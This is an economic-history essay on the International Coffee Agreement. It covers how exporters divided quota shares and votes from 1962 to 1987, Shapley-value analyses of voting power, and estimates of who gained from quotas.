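Suppose the price is 150 dollars a bag with quotas and 100 dollars without. An exporter with 2 million bags to sell would earn 200 million dollars in the free market. With a quota of 1.5 million bags it would earn 225 million, so it should accept the quota. With a quota of 1.2 million it would earn 180 million, so it would do better if the talks failed. It would break even with a quota of two-thirds of what it could otherwise sell.

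The 1983 default therefore favoured exporters with plenty of coffee and small quotas. It put pressure on exporters that relied on the higher price, including those with large quotas that would lose sales in open competition. Exporters with spare coffee could also expect to gain votes during a suspension, because their unrestricted shipments would count towards the four-year average. If quotas had held a country to 5 per cent of exports but it could sell 7 per cent without them, its average would rise by half a percentage point after one full calendar year, or about four votes.

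Importers also gained a stronger veto. In 1965, a third of the importers' votes could only have kept the existing basic quotas in place. Under the 1983 treaty, the same fraction could end quotas altogether by refusing to approve new ones.

### Bates and Lien's attempt to measure power

In *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (1984), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien study how exporters divided the quotas in 1982, treating the agreement as a weighted voting game. In such a game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its combined weight passes a threshold (Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues, *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*). In the coffee agreement, the weights were the votes and the threshold was two-thirds.

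Assuming that members acted rationally, Bates and Lien worked out which allocations the voting rules should produce. They then checked whether these included the allocations that passed and excluded the ones that failed. The test was demanding because it used rejected proposals as well as the final deal.

To measure power they used the Shapley value, which is based on how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time. The member whose votes carry it past the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. As a formula, it is the sum of:

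(t − 1)! × (N − t)! ÷ N!

over every winning coalition that would lose without that member. Here N is the number of members, t is the number in the coalition, and the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so that 3! is 6.

Take three exporters, A, B and C, with 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a threshold of 67.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
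| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6. B and C each have 1/6, although B has 50% more votes than C.

If four votes move from A to B, A has 46 votes, B has 34 and C has 20. A and C together have only 66 votes and can no longer win without B. The Shapley values become 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and zero for C, even though C still has 20 votes. A small change in quota shares could therefore have a large effect on power if it moved a coalition across the threshold, and no effect otherwise.

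Among the exporters of February 1965, Brazil had 36 per cent of the votes but a Shapley value of about 0.52 if the first ballot is treated as final. If a lone objector always loses after repeat ballots, the value falls to about 0.48, because Brazil is no longer pivotal when it joins last. With the initial votes in the 1968 treaty, the value is about 0.47 with or without repeat ballots. If repeat ballots are counted, Brazil's fall below a third of the votes therefore reduced its power on this measure by about one percentage point.

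Exporters did not divide the quotas in proportion to this kind of power, since Brazil received only 38 per cent of the basic quotas in the 1968 treaty. Production, stocks and past sales also limited what each country could ask for. In *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, Bates and Lien leave open whether the Shapley value suits these allocations.

The effect of votes on quotas is hard to measure because quotas also affect votes. Large exporters had many votes and large quotas, and would have had both even if no country had used its votes to gain a larger quota. In *On the operations of the International Coffee Agreement* (1985), Bates and Lien therefore estimated a system of simultaneous equations, in which power and quotas can influence each other at the same time. They used two-stage least squares, which first predicts each country's power from other variables and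 then uses the prediction, instead of the actual figure, to explain its quota. Generalised least squares gave almost the same estimates.

For practical reasons, they assumed that votes adjusted after one year. They accepted that this might be unrealistic but argued that it mattered little because market shares changed slowly. The actual votes for 1982 were based on four coffee years, only one of which had quotas. The assumption therefore probably exaggerates how much quotas had affected votes by then, though the error is small if exporters' shares were similar with and without quotas.

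Bates and Lien also acknowledge that the Shapley value treats all coalitions as equally likely, which they often are not. They probably were not in the coffee agreement, since OAMCAF's members voted as one on quotas, and the Latin American and African producers already had their own organisations. The definition of a winning coalition in Bates and Lien's notes also leaves out the repeat ballots.

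One reader asked them to report other versions of the model. They declined, saying that their equations followed the agreement's rules and that different equations would describe a different institution. That is a fair reason to begin with their model but a weaker one for reporting no alternatives, because another explanation, such as stocks or production, could fit the same allocation equally well.

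The abstracts and notes of these studies explain the method but omit the main results, which are how many extra bags a country gained from having more power and how many of the allocations fitted the prediction. They therefore show how one could separate the two directions of influence, but not how strong either was. Lien and Bates returned to the subject in *Political Behavior in the Coffee Agreement* (1987).

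### Did members actually count votes?

Formal votes may have mattered less than the treaties suggest. Bilder notes that commodity conferences usually work by consensus, with the chairman judging the sense of the meeting. Delegates at the 1962 conference held formal votes, including a roll call, on which international organisations to invite, a relatively minor question. The main delegations settled the quotas, the conference's most important business, through private bargaining.

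Unlike the conference, the Council had formal voting rules, but similar bodies often avoided using theirs. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) found that many economic organisations decided by consensus instead. One reason, which Zamora takes from an earlier study by McIntyre, is that governments have to carry out the decisions, so outvoting a country whose cooperation is essential achieves little. If Brazil had lost a vote and left the agreement, it could have sold its enormous stocks without limit.

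Countries with a large stake in a market have influence beyond their votes, which McIntyre called "invisible weighting". Brazil could threaten a price war whether it had 356 votes or 332. This influence makes it very hard to explain quotas by votes, because the size of a country's coffee trade produced both its votes and much of its other influence.

Voting rules can still influence an agreement that members reach by consensus. Zamora points out that a single dissenter can force a vote, and that the formal rules protect members' vital interests if consensus breaks down. A delegation has reason to settle early if it knows it would lose a vote, and to hold out if it can find 334 votes.

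For the same reason, a record of formal votes would be little evidence of who had power. Studying the allocations, as Bates and Lien did, suits such a body better, but it still has to separate the effect of votes from the effect of trade. The most useful cases would be exporters whose votes were disproportionate to their trade, such as the smallest members, whose basic votes gave them far more votes per bag than Brazil had. If having more votes led to larger quotas, these countries should have received larger shares than their production and stocks would explain.

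## What happened to quota shares while votes followed them directly?

Between 1963 and 1968 the Council let many exporters ship more coffee through waivers, special allowances and separate quotas for different types of coffee, but few gained a larger basic quota. Exports therefore shifted between countries while votes mostly stayed the same. Negotiators then wrote most of the new export shares into the 1968 treaty, and votes changed accordingly.

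### How the 1962 shares came about

Bilder reports that no delegation at the 1962 conference felt able to go home with a smaller quota than it had under the exporters' short-term agreement, or with one that left much of its current crop unsold. The delegates used the United States Department of Agriculture's estimates of exportable production, which Ethiopia and Congo (Leopoldville) attacked as far too low. Some exporters wanted to wait for new estimates due on 27 September, but dropped the idea when a rumour spread that the Department would probably postpone them.

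World Bank staff later set out the formula. Each country chose as its base its average over either the two coffee years starting in 1961–62 or the four starting in 1959–60, with some of the figures being forecasts. Countries with bases of up to 25,000 bags took no cut. Those with larger bases took cuts of 6, 8, 10 or 12 per cent, rising with size, except Brazil, which took 30 per cent. Every country then took a further cut of 1 per cent.

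Only Colombia got the figure the formula gave it. Its quota of 6.011 million bags fits a base of 6.9 million, cut by 12 per cent and then by 1 per cent. Brazil accepted less, and all the others negotiated more.

Of the seven countries that protested about their quotas at the conference, only Ethiopia had a larger basic quota by 1965–66. Its new basic quota was 1.175 million bags, which agrees with the figure inferred earlier from its votes. A temporary allowance let Haiti start 1963–64 with 499,000 bags instead of about 416,000, but the next year its quota was back in proportion to its basic quota. The other five were still waiting for the 1965 review.

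### The 1965 review and the waivers

The review ended in deadlock over production. Brazil and Colombia refused to revise basic quotas unless other members guaranteed to do more to control their output. Almost all the other exporters feared that such controls would be based on historical shares of trade and so restrict their growth more than Brazil's. Both sides were worried because most exporting countries, according to the Council's surveys, expected their exportable production to grow much faster than world demand.

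Members never agreed on new basic quotas under the 1962 treaty, so the old ones stayed in force. The Council turned to waivers instead. Article 60 let it relieve a country of an obligation that would cause serious hardship in exceptional or emergency circumstances. Exporters argued that a bumper crop qualified, because unsold stocks would put an unbearable burden on their economies. The International Coffee Organization (1966) published resolutions on waivers, selective quotas and smuggling.

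The effect is visible in the quotas at the start of each year. In 1965–66 Brazil, Guatemala, Kenya and Uganda all began with about 94 per cent of their basic quotas, as the treaty intended. By 1967–68 Brazil and Colombia began with 98 per cent of theirs, but Kenya began with 147 per cent. Kenya could ship 760,000 bags, about 252,000 more than it could have shipped at Brazil's percentage. By the same measure, Uganda had about 218,000 extra bags, El Salvador 210,000 and Honduras 132,000.

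Across all the exporters that received basic quotas in 1968, the excess totaled about 1.8 million bags. Brazil's 1967–68 quota was about 700,000 bags smaller than its 1962 share of the same total would have been. Its votes did not fall, because the waivers did not change basic quotas. Kenya's extra bags would have added about five votes if they had counted as basic quota.

World Bank staff concluded that the waivers, together with lenient penalties for excess shipments, had "virtually the same effect" as revising the basic quotas. This was true of exports, but revising the basic quotas would also have changed votes.

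### Selective quotas

Selective quotas, which the Council adjusted separately for each type of coffee, also changed shares without changing votes. The price range the Council adopted in March 1965 used one average price for all coffee, so a fall in the price of one type could lead to a quota cut for every exporter. Most importers and the robusta exporters wanted separate adjustments. The 1962 treaty had provided for equal percentage changes, and in November 1965 an advisory panel reported on whether a selective system was legal.

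In 1966–67 the Council set four price ranges, in cents a pound:

| Type of coffee | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian milds | 43.50 | 47.50 |
| Other milds | 40.50 | 44.50 |
| Unwashed arabicas | 37.50 | 41.50 |
| Robustas | 30.50 | 34.50 |

The Council cut quotas for a type of coffee if its price stayed below its floor for fifteen market days in a row, and raised them if the price stayed above the ceiling. Each country was placed entirely in the group for its main type of coffee, so Ethiopia's and Brazil's quotas moved together.

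During that first year, exporters of milds lost about 1.5 million bags and robusta exporters gained about 0.5 million. Colombia's quota fell from 5.78 to 5.42 million bags, which reduced its share of the total from 12.3 to 11.9 per cent. Uganda's rose from 2.01 to 2.11 million, and its share from 4.3 to 4.6 per cent. If votes had followed annual quotas, Colombia would have lost about four votes and Uganda gained about three.

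African producers had asked in 1962 for shares that responded to demand, and selective quotas gave them part of what they wanted. Exporters of milds opposed the system and won a limit on it in the 1968 treaty, which capped selective cuts in any year at 5 per cent of a country's annual quota but set no limit on increases.

### The shares set in 1968

The basic quotas became the main dispute again when members renegotiated the treaty. They rejected several formulas before compiling a figure for each country. They began with much the same base years and cuts as in 1962, then added bags for trees planted before the first treaty took effect, for surplus stocks, and for countries that earned at least 40 per cent of their foreign exchange from coffee.

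The figures added up to 55 million bags, although the global annual quota for 1967–68 had started at about 48 million. Members adopted the total anyway, and the principal signatories then met privately and changed individual quotas without changing the total. The inflated total let most countries report a larger basic quota at home even if their share had fallen. Brazil's basic quota rose by 2.9 million bags, but at an annual total of 48 million, its new share came to about half a million fewer bags than its old one.

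The table compares shares among the exporters that received basic quotas in 1968. The last column applies the 1968 vote formula to the change between the two treaties, leaving out the effects of changes in membership.

| Exporter | Share of basic quotas, 1962 treaty | Share of annual quotas, start of 1967–68 | Share of basic quotas, 1968 treaty | Votes gained or lost from the new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
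| Brazil | 39.1% | 37.6% | 38.0% | −9 |
| Colombia | 13.1% | 12.6% | 12.7% | −3 |
| OAMCAF (group) | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | +5 |
| El Salvador | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.5% | +3 |
| Guatemala | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | +3 |
| Kenya | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | +4 |
| Tanzania | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +3 |
| Honduras | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | +1 |
| Venezuela | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | −4 |

For most of these countries, the 1968 share was close to the one they already had in 1967–68. Tanzania and Venezuela are the main exceptions. Kenya had been exporting at its higher share for two years before the treaty gave it the matching votes. Brazil and Colombia regained a little of the share they had lost because of the waivers.

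They also got some of the production controls they had demanded since 1965. Brazil and Colombia, with the support of the major importers, had made these a condition of accepting the treaty. Each exporter now had to submit a production goal for approval. If the Council found that a country was doing too little to meet its goal, the country could get no further increase in its exports and might lose its votes. The treaty also limited waivers to events such as strikes, floods and war that interfered with the movement of coffee, so a country could no longer get one for a bumper crop.

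### Did delegates choose these devices to protect votes?

Only one of the devices used under the 1962 treaty changed votes at the time.

| Device | Example | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| New basic quota | Ethiopia: 325,000 bags more than in the treaty list | Raised Ethiopia's, lowered others' |
| Temporary treaty allowance | Haiti: about 83,000 bags in 1963–64 | None |
| Redistribution of shortfalls | About 298,000 bags in June 1964 | None |
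| Waivers and similar allowances | About 1.8 million bags in 1967–68 | None until the 1968 treaty |
| Selective quotas | Robustas up 0.5 million bags, milds down 1.5 million in 1966–67 | None |

Delegates knew that extra exports could affect votes, since the footnotes to both treaties excluded some allowances from the count. But the recorded arguments over waivers and selective quotas were about hardship, stocks, prices and consumer demand. Convenience explains the waivers well enough. The review had failed, several countries had more coffee than they could legally sell, and a waiver helped them without renegotiating everyone's share.

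Brazil's position is further evidence against a voting motive. If Brazil had cared mainly about its votes, it should have preferred waivers to new basic quotas, because waivers left its votes intact. But in the 1968 talks, Brazil and Colombia wanted to abolish waivers, saying that members had abused them and that waivers distorted the allocation of quotas. The two countries seem to have been defending their sales.

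Brazil also accepted 332 votes, two short of a blocking minority. Its 1962 share would have given it about 342. It could have gained the two votes with about 100,000 more bags, taken from other exporters within the same total. That was less than 0.5 per cent of its quota, and the principal signatories were adjusting the figures in private. Brazil may have tried and failed to get those bags, but no such attempt appears in the World Bank's account. The repeat ballots also gave it little reason to concede much for two more votes.

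The thirteen smallest exporters, which had no basic quotas under the 1968 treaty, also bargained over export volumes. They first asked to export up to 100,000 bags each without restriction, later asked for 10 per cent compound growth a year, and settled for simple growth at the same rate. Their combined exports would have earned fewer than ten votes, so they gave up little voting power.

Exporters had fought over shares even when votes did not depend on them. Daniels's *The Interamerican Coffee Agreement* describes the quota talks of 1940, in which some countries wanted quotas based on total production and others on past sales to the United States. Neither basis won general acceptance, and the final quotas were a negotiated compromise. That agreement gave Brazil nine votes, Colombia three and every other producer one. Because these votes were fixed, the dispute suggests that the money at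 stake was enough to make countries fight over quotas.

The major exporters probably could not dominate the 1968 talks, although World Bank staff thought that they and the major importers had enough votes to do so but chose to accommodate smaller exporters. Brazil and Colombia together had fewer than 500 of the 667 exporter votes needed to pass a new allocation. They could block one, but the treaty was about to expire, and they needed the smaller exporters to join its successor.

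### Why quotas lapsed and the vote rule changed

The 1968 basic quotas were meant to last five coffee years, until September 1973. Shares therefore had only one general revision in a decade of the direct link, which is little evidence of how the link would have worked over many revisions.

Quotas ended mainly because exporters and importers disagreed about price. After the United States devalued the dollar in December 1971, exporters asked for higher coffee prices because their dollar earnings bought less abroad, but importers resisted. By December 1972, when the economic clauses came up for renewal, frosts in Brazil in 1969 and 1972 had also made coffee scarcer, so exporters had less need of quotas to hold up the price.

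When members deadlocked over shares, as they did in 1965, they could keep using the old basic quotas for years, but they had to agree on a new total quota every year. The Senate Finance Committee explained in 1965 that exports would be unlimited if the Council did not agree on an annual quota.

No direct evidence links the 1976 change in the vote rule to rivalry over votes, and the treaty gives no reason for the change. The structure of the new agreement suggests the reason was practical. The treaty came into force without quotas, and its formula would produce basic quotas only if prices fell far enough to require them. But members needed votes from the first day, and the 1968 basic quotas were by then eight years old. Figures for past exports were available immediately, and importers' votes had always been based on past trade.

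The first distribution of votes also makes a struggle for power less likely. It used only years with quotas, so it would have stayed fairly close to the old shares. Exporters with growing sales could still expect to gain later, as newer years entered the average, without winning a revision of basic quotas in the Council. This gave them a reason to support the change, but there is no record that they asked for it on those grounds.

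## Why did exporters fight over quota shares from 1980 to 1987?

Exporters fought mainly over money. In the 1980s each percentage point of the quota was worth roughly 20 to 30 million dollars a year, because coffee exported under quota sold for much more than coffee exported to countries outside the agreement. A larger share also brought more votes, but only slowly, and no delegation is on record as wanting quota for that reason.

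### The return of quotas in 1980

High prices after the 1975 frost had led growers to plant more coffee, and by 1979 stocks were rising and prices were about to fall. In 1980 Brazil called for quotas to return on the terms of the 1976 treaty, according to Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró's *Mild arabica coffee trade at a time of market regulation*, a study centred on Costa Rica.

Those terms suited Brazil. The treaty's formula did not count exports after 1977–78, so it left out the coffee from trees planted since the frost. Mexico, Colombia, the five Central American exporters, India and Ethiopia had all expanded and stood to lose quota share.

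Quotas probably returned in October 1980. Jarvis (2005) gives that month in *The Rise and Decline of Rent-Seeking Activity in the Brazilian Coffee Sector*, and Arnold puts the start in the last quarter of the year, although Herrmann (1989) dates it to September.

The table uses Arnold's figures. The quota columns give each country's percentage of the global annual quota at the start of the year, and the export columns give its percentage of all exporting members' exports.

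| Exporter | Exports, 1978–79 (no quotas) | Quota, 1980–81 | Quota, 1981–82 | Quota, 1982–83 | Exports, 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 21.6 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Colombia | 18.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Ivory Coast | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Indonesia | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| El Salvador | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Mexico | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
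| Guatemala | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Costa Rica | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| India | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Brazil's quota share rose by 3.6 percentage points in two years, or about 2 million bags out of a total of 56 million. Colombia's share fell by 1.6 points and Indonesia's by 1.1.

### The 1982 allocation and Annex 3

The producers of other milds, led by Costa Rica and Mexico, responded by organising. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró, drawing on a 1982 report by Costa Rica's coffee institute, write that the group gathered 186 votes, more than the producers of Colombian milds had. It demanded larger quotas for mild coffee and prices that reflected quality.

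The coalition's votes did not get it larger quotas. The share of the total held by the eleven other-milds producers with basic quotas fell from about 24.9 per cent at the start of 1980–81 to 23.1 per cent at the start of 1981–82 and 21.6 per cent at the start of 1982–83. With 186 votes, the coalition was 148 short of a blocking minority, so it could not stop an allocation it disliked unless other exporters joined it or importers with a third of the importers' votes also opposed the allocation.

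Members were negotiating the next treaty at the same time. The International Coffee Council had extended the 1976 agreement to 30 September 1983, on condition that it decide on proposed changes before 1 July 1982. The Council adopted the new treaty on 16 September 1982, according to the United Nations Treaty Series.

Annex 3 of that treaty fixed the shares for 1983–84. In Arnold's table, every exporter except Angola began 1983–84 with the same percentage as in 1982–83. The annex therefore made the 1982 allocation, which Bates and Lien analysed as a voting game, part of the treaty.

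Two small exporters, Jamaica and Malawi, recorded protests when they signed. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office text includes Jamaica's declaration. Jamaica had been allowed to export up to 40,000 bags a year and had planned the development of its Blue Mountain area on that basis, but the 1982 talks cut its limit to 17,388 bags, its projected exports for one year. Malawi declared its quota inadequate for its present and future production.

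The next test was the deadline of 30 September 1984, by which the Council had to set new basic quotas or let quotas lapse. Quotas continued, and the shares apparently did not change. Federación Nacional de Cafeteros de Colombia's *Informe del Gerente General* (1987), the annual report of Colombia's coffee growers' federation, lists the shares in force until February 1986. They match Annex 3 once each is scaled down slightly to make room for the Philippines, which the annex had treated separately. Brazil's 30.83 per cent became 30.55 and Colombia's 16.28 became 16.13. (These percentages are higher than Arnold's because they leave out exporters without basic quotas.)

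### What the stock rule rewarded

From October 1984, verified stocks also determined how up to 30 per cent of the quota available to the main exporters was divided. No member could receive more than 40 per cent of the part based on stocks unless the Council chose another limit. If the full 30 per cent was in use, a country could therefore get at most 12 per cent of that quota from its stocks. Brazil, with 30.83 per cent of the basic quotas, could have received at most 33.6 per cent of that quota in all.

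Two invented exporters, A and B, have equal basic quotas. Exporter A has stored coffee from several good harvests. Exporter B has planted new trees and sells each crop soon after picking it. The main exporters have 54 million bags to divide.

| | Exporter A | Exporter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of basic quotas | 4% | 4% |
| Share of verified stocks | 10% | 1% |
| Bags from the fixed part (37.8 million) | 1,512,000 | 1,512,000 |
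| Bags from the stock part (16.2 million) | 1,620,000 | 162,000 |
| Annual quota | 3,132,000 | 1,674,000 |
| Share of the total | 5.8% | 3.1% |

Exporter A may sell almost twice as much as B, even if B now grows more coffee. Suppose B's harvest rises by 500,000 bags. If B sells them outside the quota market, its quota stays the same. If B stores them, and all exporters together held 40 million bags in stock before, its next quota rises by about 200,000 bags.

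The rule rewarded countries for holding coffee off the market, which helped support the price and gave importers a reserve against frost. Countries that could not store much benefited less. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró note that washed arabica in its parchment keeps for only six to eight months, so producers of milds could not build up large stocks. Colombia, a large exception, also grows washed arabica, but its federation's warehousing company held 12.2 million bags in September 1984. Money and warehouses probably mattered as much as the type of bean, and Costa Rica had far less of both.

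### Drought and suspension

In late 1985 a drought in Brazil made quotas unnecessary for a while, which paused the argument over shares. The Council had aimed for a price of 120 to 140 cents a pound. In January 1986 the Organization's indicator price passed 210 cents, even though members had raised the global quota to 63 million bags.

Under the treaty, quotas stopped if prices stayed high for long enough. If the highest trigger for releasing more coffee was 140 cents, for example, quotas would lapse once the fifteen-day average had stayed at or above about 145 cents for 30 to 45 market days. The exact period depended on whether members had already made all the quota increases. The Colombian federation dates the suspension to 19 February 1986, and Herrmann also puts it in February, but Jarvis puts it in March.

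That September, Colombia tried to get other members to agree on how quotas would return if prices fell. Most producers and consumers expected coffee to stay scarce and saw no need for an agreement. By the end of December, the price was barely above 120 cents. Brazil's damaged crop had come to 14 million bags instead of the expected 11 million, and forecasters predicted a very large crop for 1987.

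### The case for recent production and the case for Brazil

The other-milds producers, by then called the dissidents, wanted new shares before quotas returned. According to Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró, they asked for quotas based on what each country could export, once it had filled its existing quota. Colombia accepted this condition but Brazil rejected it.

Trade figures supported the dissidents. In 1984–85 Costa Rica supplied 3.0 per cent of members' exports, but its quota share had been 2.0 per cent. Guatemala, Mexico and Indonesia also exported more than their quota shares, partly by selling cheaply outside the quota market. They could grow the coffee and find buyers for it, but the old shares kept much of it out of the higher-priced quota market. The dissidents also complained about quality, because low-grade coffee with a quota could sell for more than better coffee without one.

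Brazil could reasonably reply that its exports were at their lowest after frosts and droughts, so a formula based on a few recent years could turn one bad harvest into a permanent loss of quota share. Arnold reports that members had already debated in the 1970s whether to cut Brazil's share because its crop was exposed to the weather.

Brazil also had a historical reason to distrust recent production as a measure. Its rivals had expanded whenever it held back coffee by itself, and in Jarvis's account it had sought international quotas largely so that it could support the price without steadily losing its share. If members updated quota shares whenever a rival planted more trees, Brazil would again lose share while supporting the price.

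Reuters' *Coffee May Fall More Before New Quota Talks* reports a more technical objection from Jorio Dauster, the president of the Brazilian Coffee Institute. Members could count exports to members, exports to non-members or stocks, and each measure would divide the quota differently. Brazil wanted all three considered, with a set part of the quota depending on stocks. No formula was neutral. The exporters that called for objective criteria favoured those that suited them, and so did Brazil, which had large stocks and a large historical share.

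### The failed talks of early 1987

Exporters met in late January 1987, agreed unanimously that they needed quotas and drew up a first plan. Talks with importers in the Council followed in February and broke down in early March, probably late on Monday the 2nd. Reuters reported that the New York price for May delivery fell by more than 15 cents the next day, to 108 cents a pound. The Los Angeles Times article *Coffee prices again tumbled on world markets* (1987) reported that it had fallen to 104 cents by Wednesday morning.

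The importers wanted average exports and stocks to determine each country's share. They objected to the earlier "ad hoc" method, in which exporters bargained among themselves while importers waited in the corridors. The exporters offered temporary quotas that would lapse if members could not find a lasting basis for them. The importers would have accepted a delay in quotas if members agreed on a formula at once. One importing delegate told Reuters that promises were no longer enough after exporters had declined to discuss the question in 1986.

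The importers had enough votes to insist. Based on 1984–85 shares of trade, the United States would have held about 280 of the importers' 1,000 votes, down from 400 in 1965 and too few to block a decision alone. Together with the Netherlands and Britain, which the Colombian federation names as unsympathetic to the agreement, it would have had about 360, enough to block one.

Colombia's federation blamed the breakdown more on inflexibility over the criteria for setting percentages than on the percentages themselves. It also mentioned a wider trade quarrel between the United States and Brazil. Colombia was trying to mediate at the time, so the federation had some reason to play down the disagreement among exporters. But the settlement reached later that year moved very little quota between them, which supports the federation's view that the percentages mattered less than the criteria.

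### The settlement of October 1987

Colombia's mediation began with a forecast that exporting countries would have about 79 million bags available in 1987–88, after their own consumption, for a market that needed 65 or 66 million. The federation estimated that if they all tried to sell everything, they could lose up to a third of their coffee income, or 3 to 4 billion dollars.

In the free market of 1986–87, Colombia exported a record 12 million bags, 5 per cent more than the year before, but its receipts fell by 30 per cent, from $2.87 billion to $2.01 billion. It could sell that much only because Brazil was still short of coffee.

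Brazil responded by showing how much it could sell. It shipped 6.8 million bags between July and September 1987, more than double its exports in the opening quarters of the coffee year. According to the federation, Brazil was prioritizing its share of the world market and would accept a temporary loss of export income to keep it. Brazil also depended less on coffee than it once had, so failed talks would do it less harm.

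Colombia negotiated mostly in separate meetings with Brazil, the United States, African producers and the Central Americans. It proposed formulas that combined objective criteria with traditional shares, and revised them after each round. Members agreed in London, and quotas returned on 6 October 1987.

The agreement set shares for the treaty's last two coffee years and restored the price range of 120 to 140 cents. The global quota started at 58 million bags, but the average price on 7 October was only about 106 cents, which triggered an immediate cut to 56.5 million under the members' rules. The table compares shares among exporters with basic quotas. The last column converts each change in share into bags, based on the 54.1 million bags initially available to these exporters.

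| Exporter | Share until 18 February 1986 | Share from 6 October 1987 | Change in points | Change in bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30.55% | 30.48% | −0.07 | −38,000 |
| Colombia | 16.13% | 16.17% | +0.04 | +22,000 |
| OAMCAF members | 11.85% | 11.34% | −0.51 | −276,000 |
| Indonesia | 4.51% | 4.75% | +0.24 | +130,000 |
| El Salvador | 4.44% | 3.94% | −0.50 | −271,000 |
| Uganda | 4.40% | 4.39% | −0.01 | −5,000 |
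| Mexico | 3.62% | 4.04% | +0.42 | +227,000 |
| Guatemala | 3.44% | 3.35% | −0.09 | −49,000 |
| Costa Rica | 2.14% | 2.46% | +0.32 | +173,000 |
| India | 1.23% | 1.41% | +0.18 | +97,000 |

Across all exporters, only 1.5 per cent of the quota changed hands. Mexico and Costa Rica, which had led the dissidents, gained the most. El Salvador and the French-speaking African group, which had been exporting less than their quota shares, lost the most. Brazil kept almost all of its share. These changes moved quotas towards recent exports, as the dissidents and importers wanted, but only slightly. Indonesia gained only a quarter of a percentage point, although its share of exports had exceeded its share of the quota by about three points.

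The stock rule had also changed by 1987–88, when quotas followed a single set of shares, with no separate 30 per cent based on stocks. Vinod Thomas, discussing Herrmann's paper at a conference in August 1988, put the weight of stocks at 16 per cent of a country's quota. The negotiators had probably built stocks into the shares, at about half the weight the treaty originally gave them.

### Who gained from quotas?

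The fullest country-by-country estimates come from Herrmann (1989), in *National Interests in International Commodity Agreements*. He used a statistical model of the world coffee market to estimate what prices and trade would have been in 1982 and 1983 without the agreement, and compared the results with actual prices and trade.

Quotas raised the average price in the quota market by 30 per cent, from 2,130 to 2,774 dollars a tonne. They lowered the price elsewhere by 10 per cent, to 1,912 dollars, because exporters sold some of their surplus there. Exporting members sold 6 per cent less coffee but earned 17 per cent more from it.

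| Exporter | Yearly gain over a free market (million dollars) | Yearly gain over leaving alone (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 582 | 2,532 |
| Colombia | 332 | 1,448 |
| Ivory Coast | 151 | 600 |
| El Salvador | 87 | 324 |
| Indonesia | 71 | 439 |
| Mexico | 54 | 284 |
| Costa Rica | 36 | 149 |

The first column compares the agreement with no agreement. The second compares membership with being the only country to leave, which would have meant selling the whole crop at the lower outside price. The first comparison fits the disputes of the 1980s better, because failure to agree on basic quotas would have ended quotas for everyone. The second is least realistic for Brazil, because the agreement probably would not have survived if Brazil had left.

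Every exporter, including the dissidents, gained on both measures. Costa Rica therefore risked a loss by holding out for a better share, at least at 1982–83 prices. Herrmann also found that countries with larger coffee exports gained more, and that the gains had no clear relation to income per head. Brazil received about 29 per cent of the exporters' total gain, almost exactly its quota share.

These figures probably overstate the gains. Thomas objected that Herrmann had left out the cost of storing unsold coffee, which for Colombia came to about 40 million dollars a year, or 12 per cent of its estimated gain. He also asked why the gains for individual exporters added up to about 2.0 billion dollars when the overall model gave 1.7 billion.

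The choice of years matters even more. Quotas applied throughout 1982 and 1983, so Herrmann's estimates miss what happened when they stopped. Jarvis reports that in simulations by Akiyama and Varangis (1990), quotas steadied prices and raised them while in force, but may have lowered the average price over the whole period, including years without quotas. Exporters built up stocks under quotas and sold them once the limits ended. The years after February 1986 fit this pattern, since exporting countries ran down their stocks by about 4 million bags in 1985–86 and again in 1986–87.

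A country's gain from quotas did not always reach its growers or its treasury. Jarvis studied the competition within Brazil for the profits that quotas created. Brazil's coffee institute decided which firms could export under the quota, and it paid rebates to foreign buyers partly to protect Brazil's share. Much of the gain went to exporters, officials and those buyers, and Jarvis concludes that Brazil as a whole did not benefit. For Indonesia, he cites an estimate that the waste from such competition exceeded any gain the agreement could have brought. Exporting firms and officials could therefore want a larger national quota even when their country gained little from it.

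### A percentage point in dollars and in votes

One per cent of the 58-million-bag quota of 1987 was 580,000 bags. The table sets out what that was worth in a year.

| One percentage point of the global annual quota | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Total sales at 130 cents a pound | 100 million dollars |
| Extra income over selling the same coffee to non-members, at Herrmann's 1982–83 prices | 30 million dollars |
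| Brazil's average profit from its quota, 1981–88, per point (Jarvis) | 22 million dollars |
| Exporters' average gain over a free market, per point (Herrmann) | 20 million dollars |
| Exporters' votes, after four years at the higher share | 8 of 1,000 |

The first figure overstates the stakes, because an exporter without the quota could still have sold most of the coffee somewhere. The second fits a dispute over shares best, because it measures the gain of about 52 dollars a country made by moving a bag from the cheap market to the expensive one. The third is Jarvis's average of 635 million dollars a year divided by Brazil's share of 28.5 per cent. His average includes the suspension of 1986–87, so a point was probably worth more while quotas were in force.

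These prices also made storing coffee attractive. The hypothetical Exporter B could have earned about 10 million dollars a year from the 200,000 bags of quota it gained by storing 500,000 bags. Storage would have cost less than 2 million dollars at the rate Thomas gives for Colombia.

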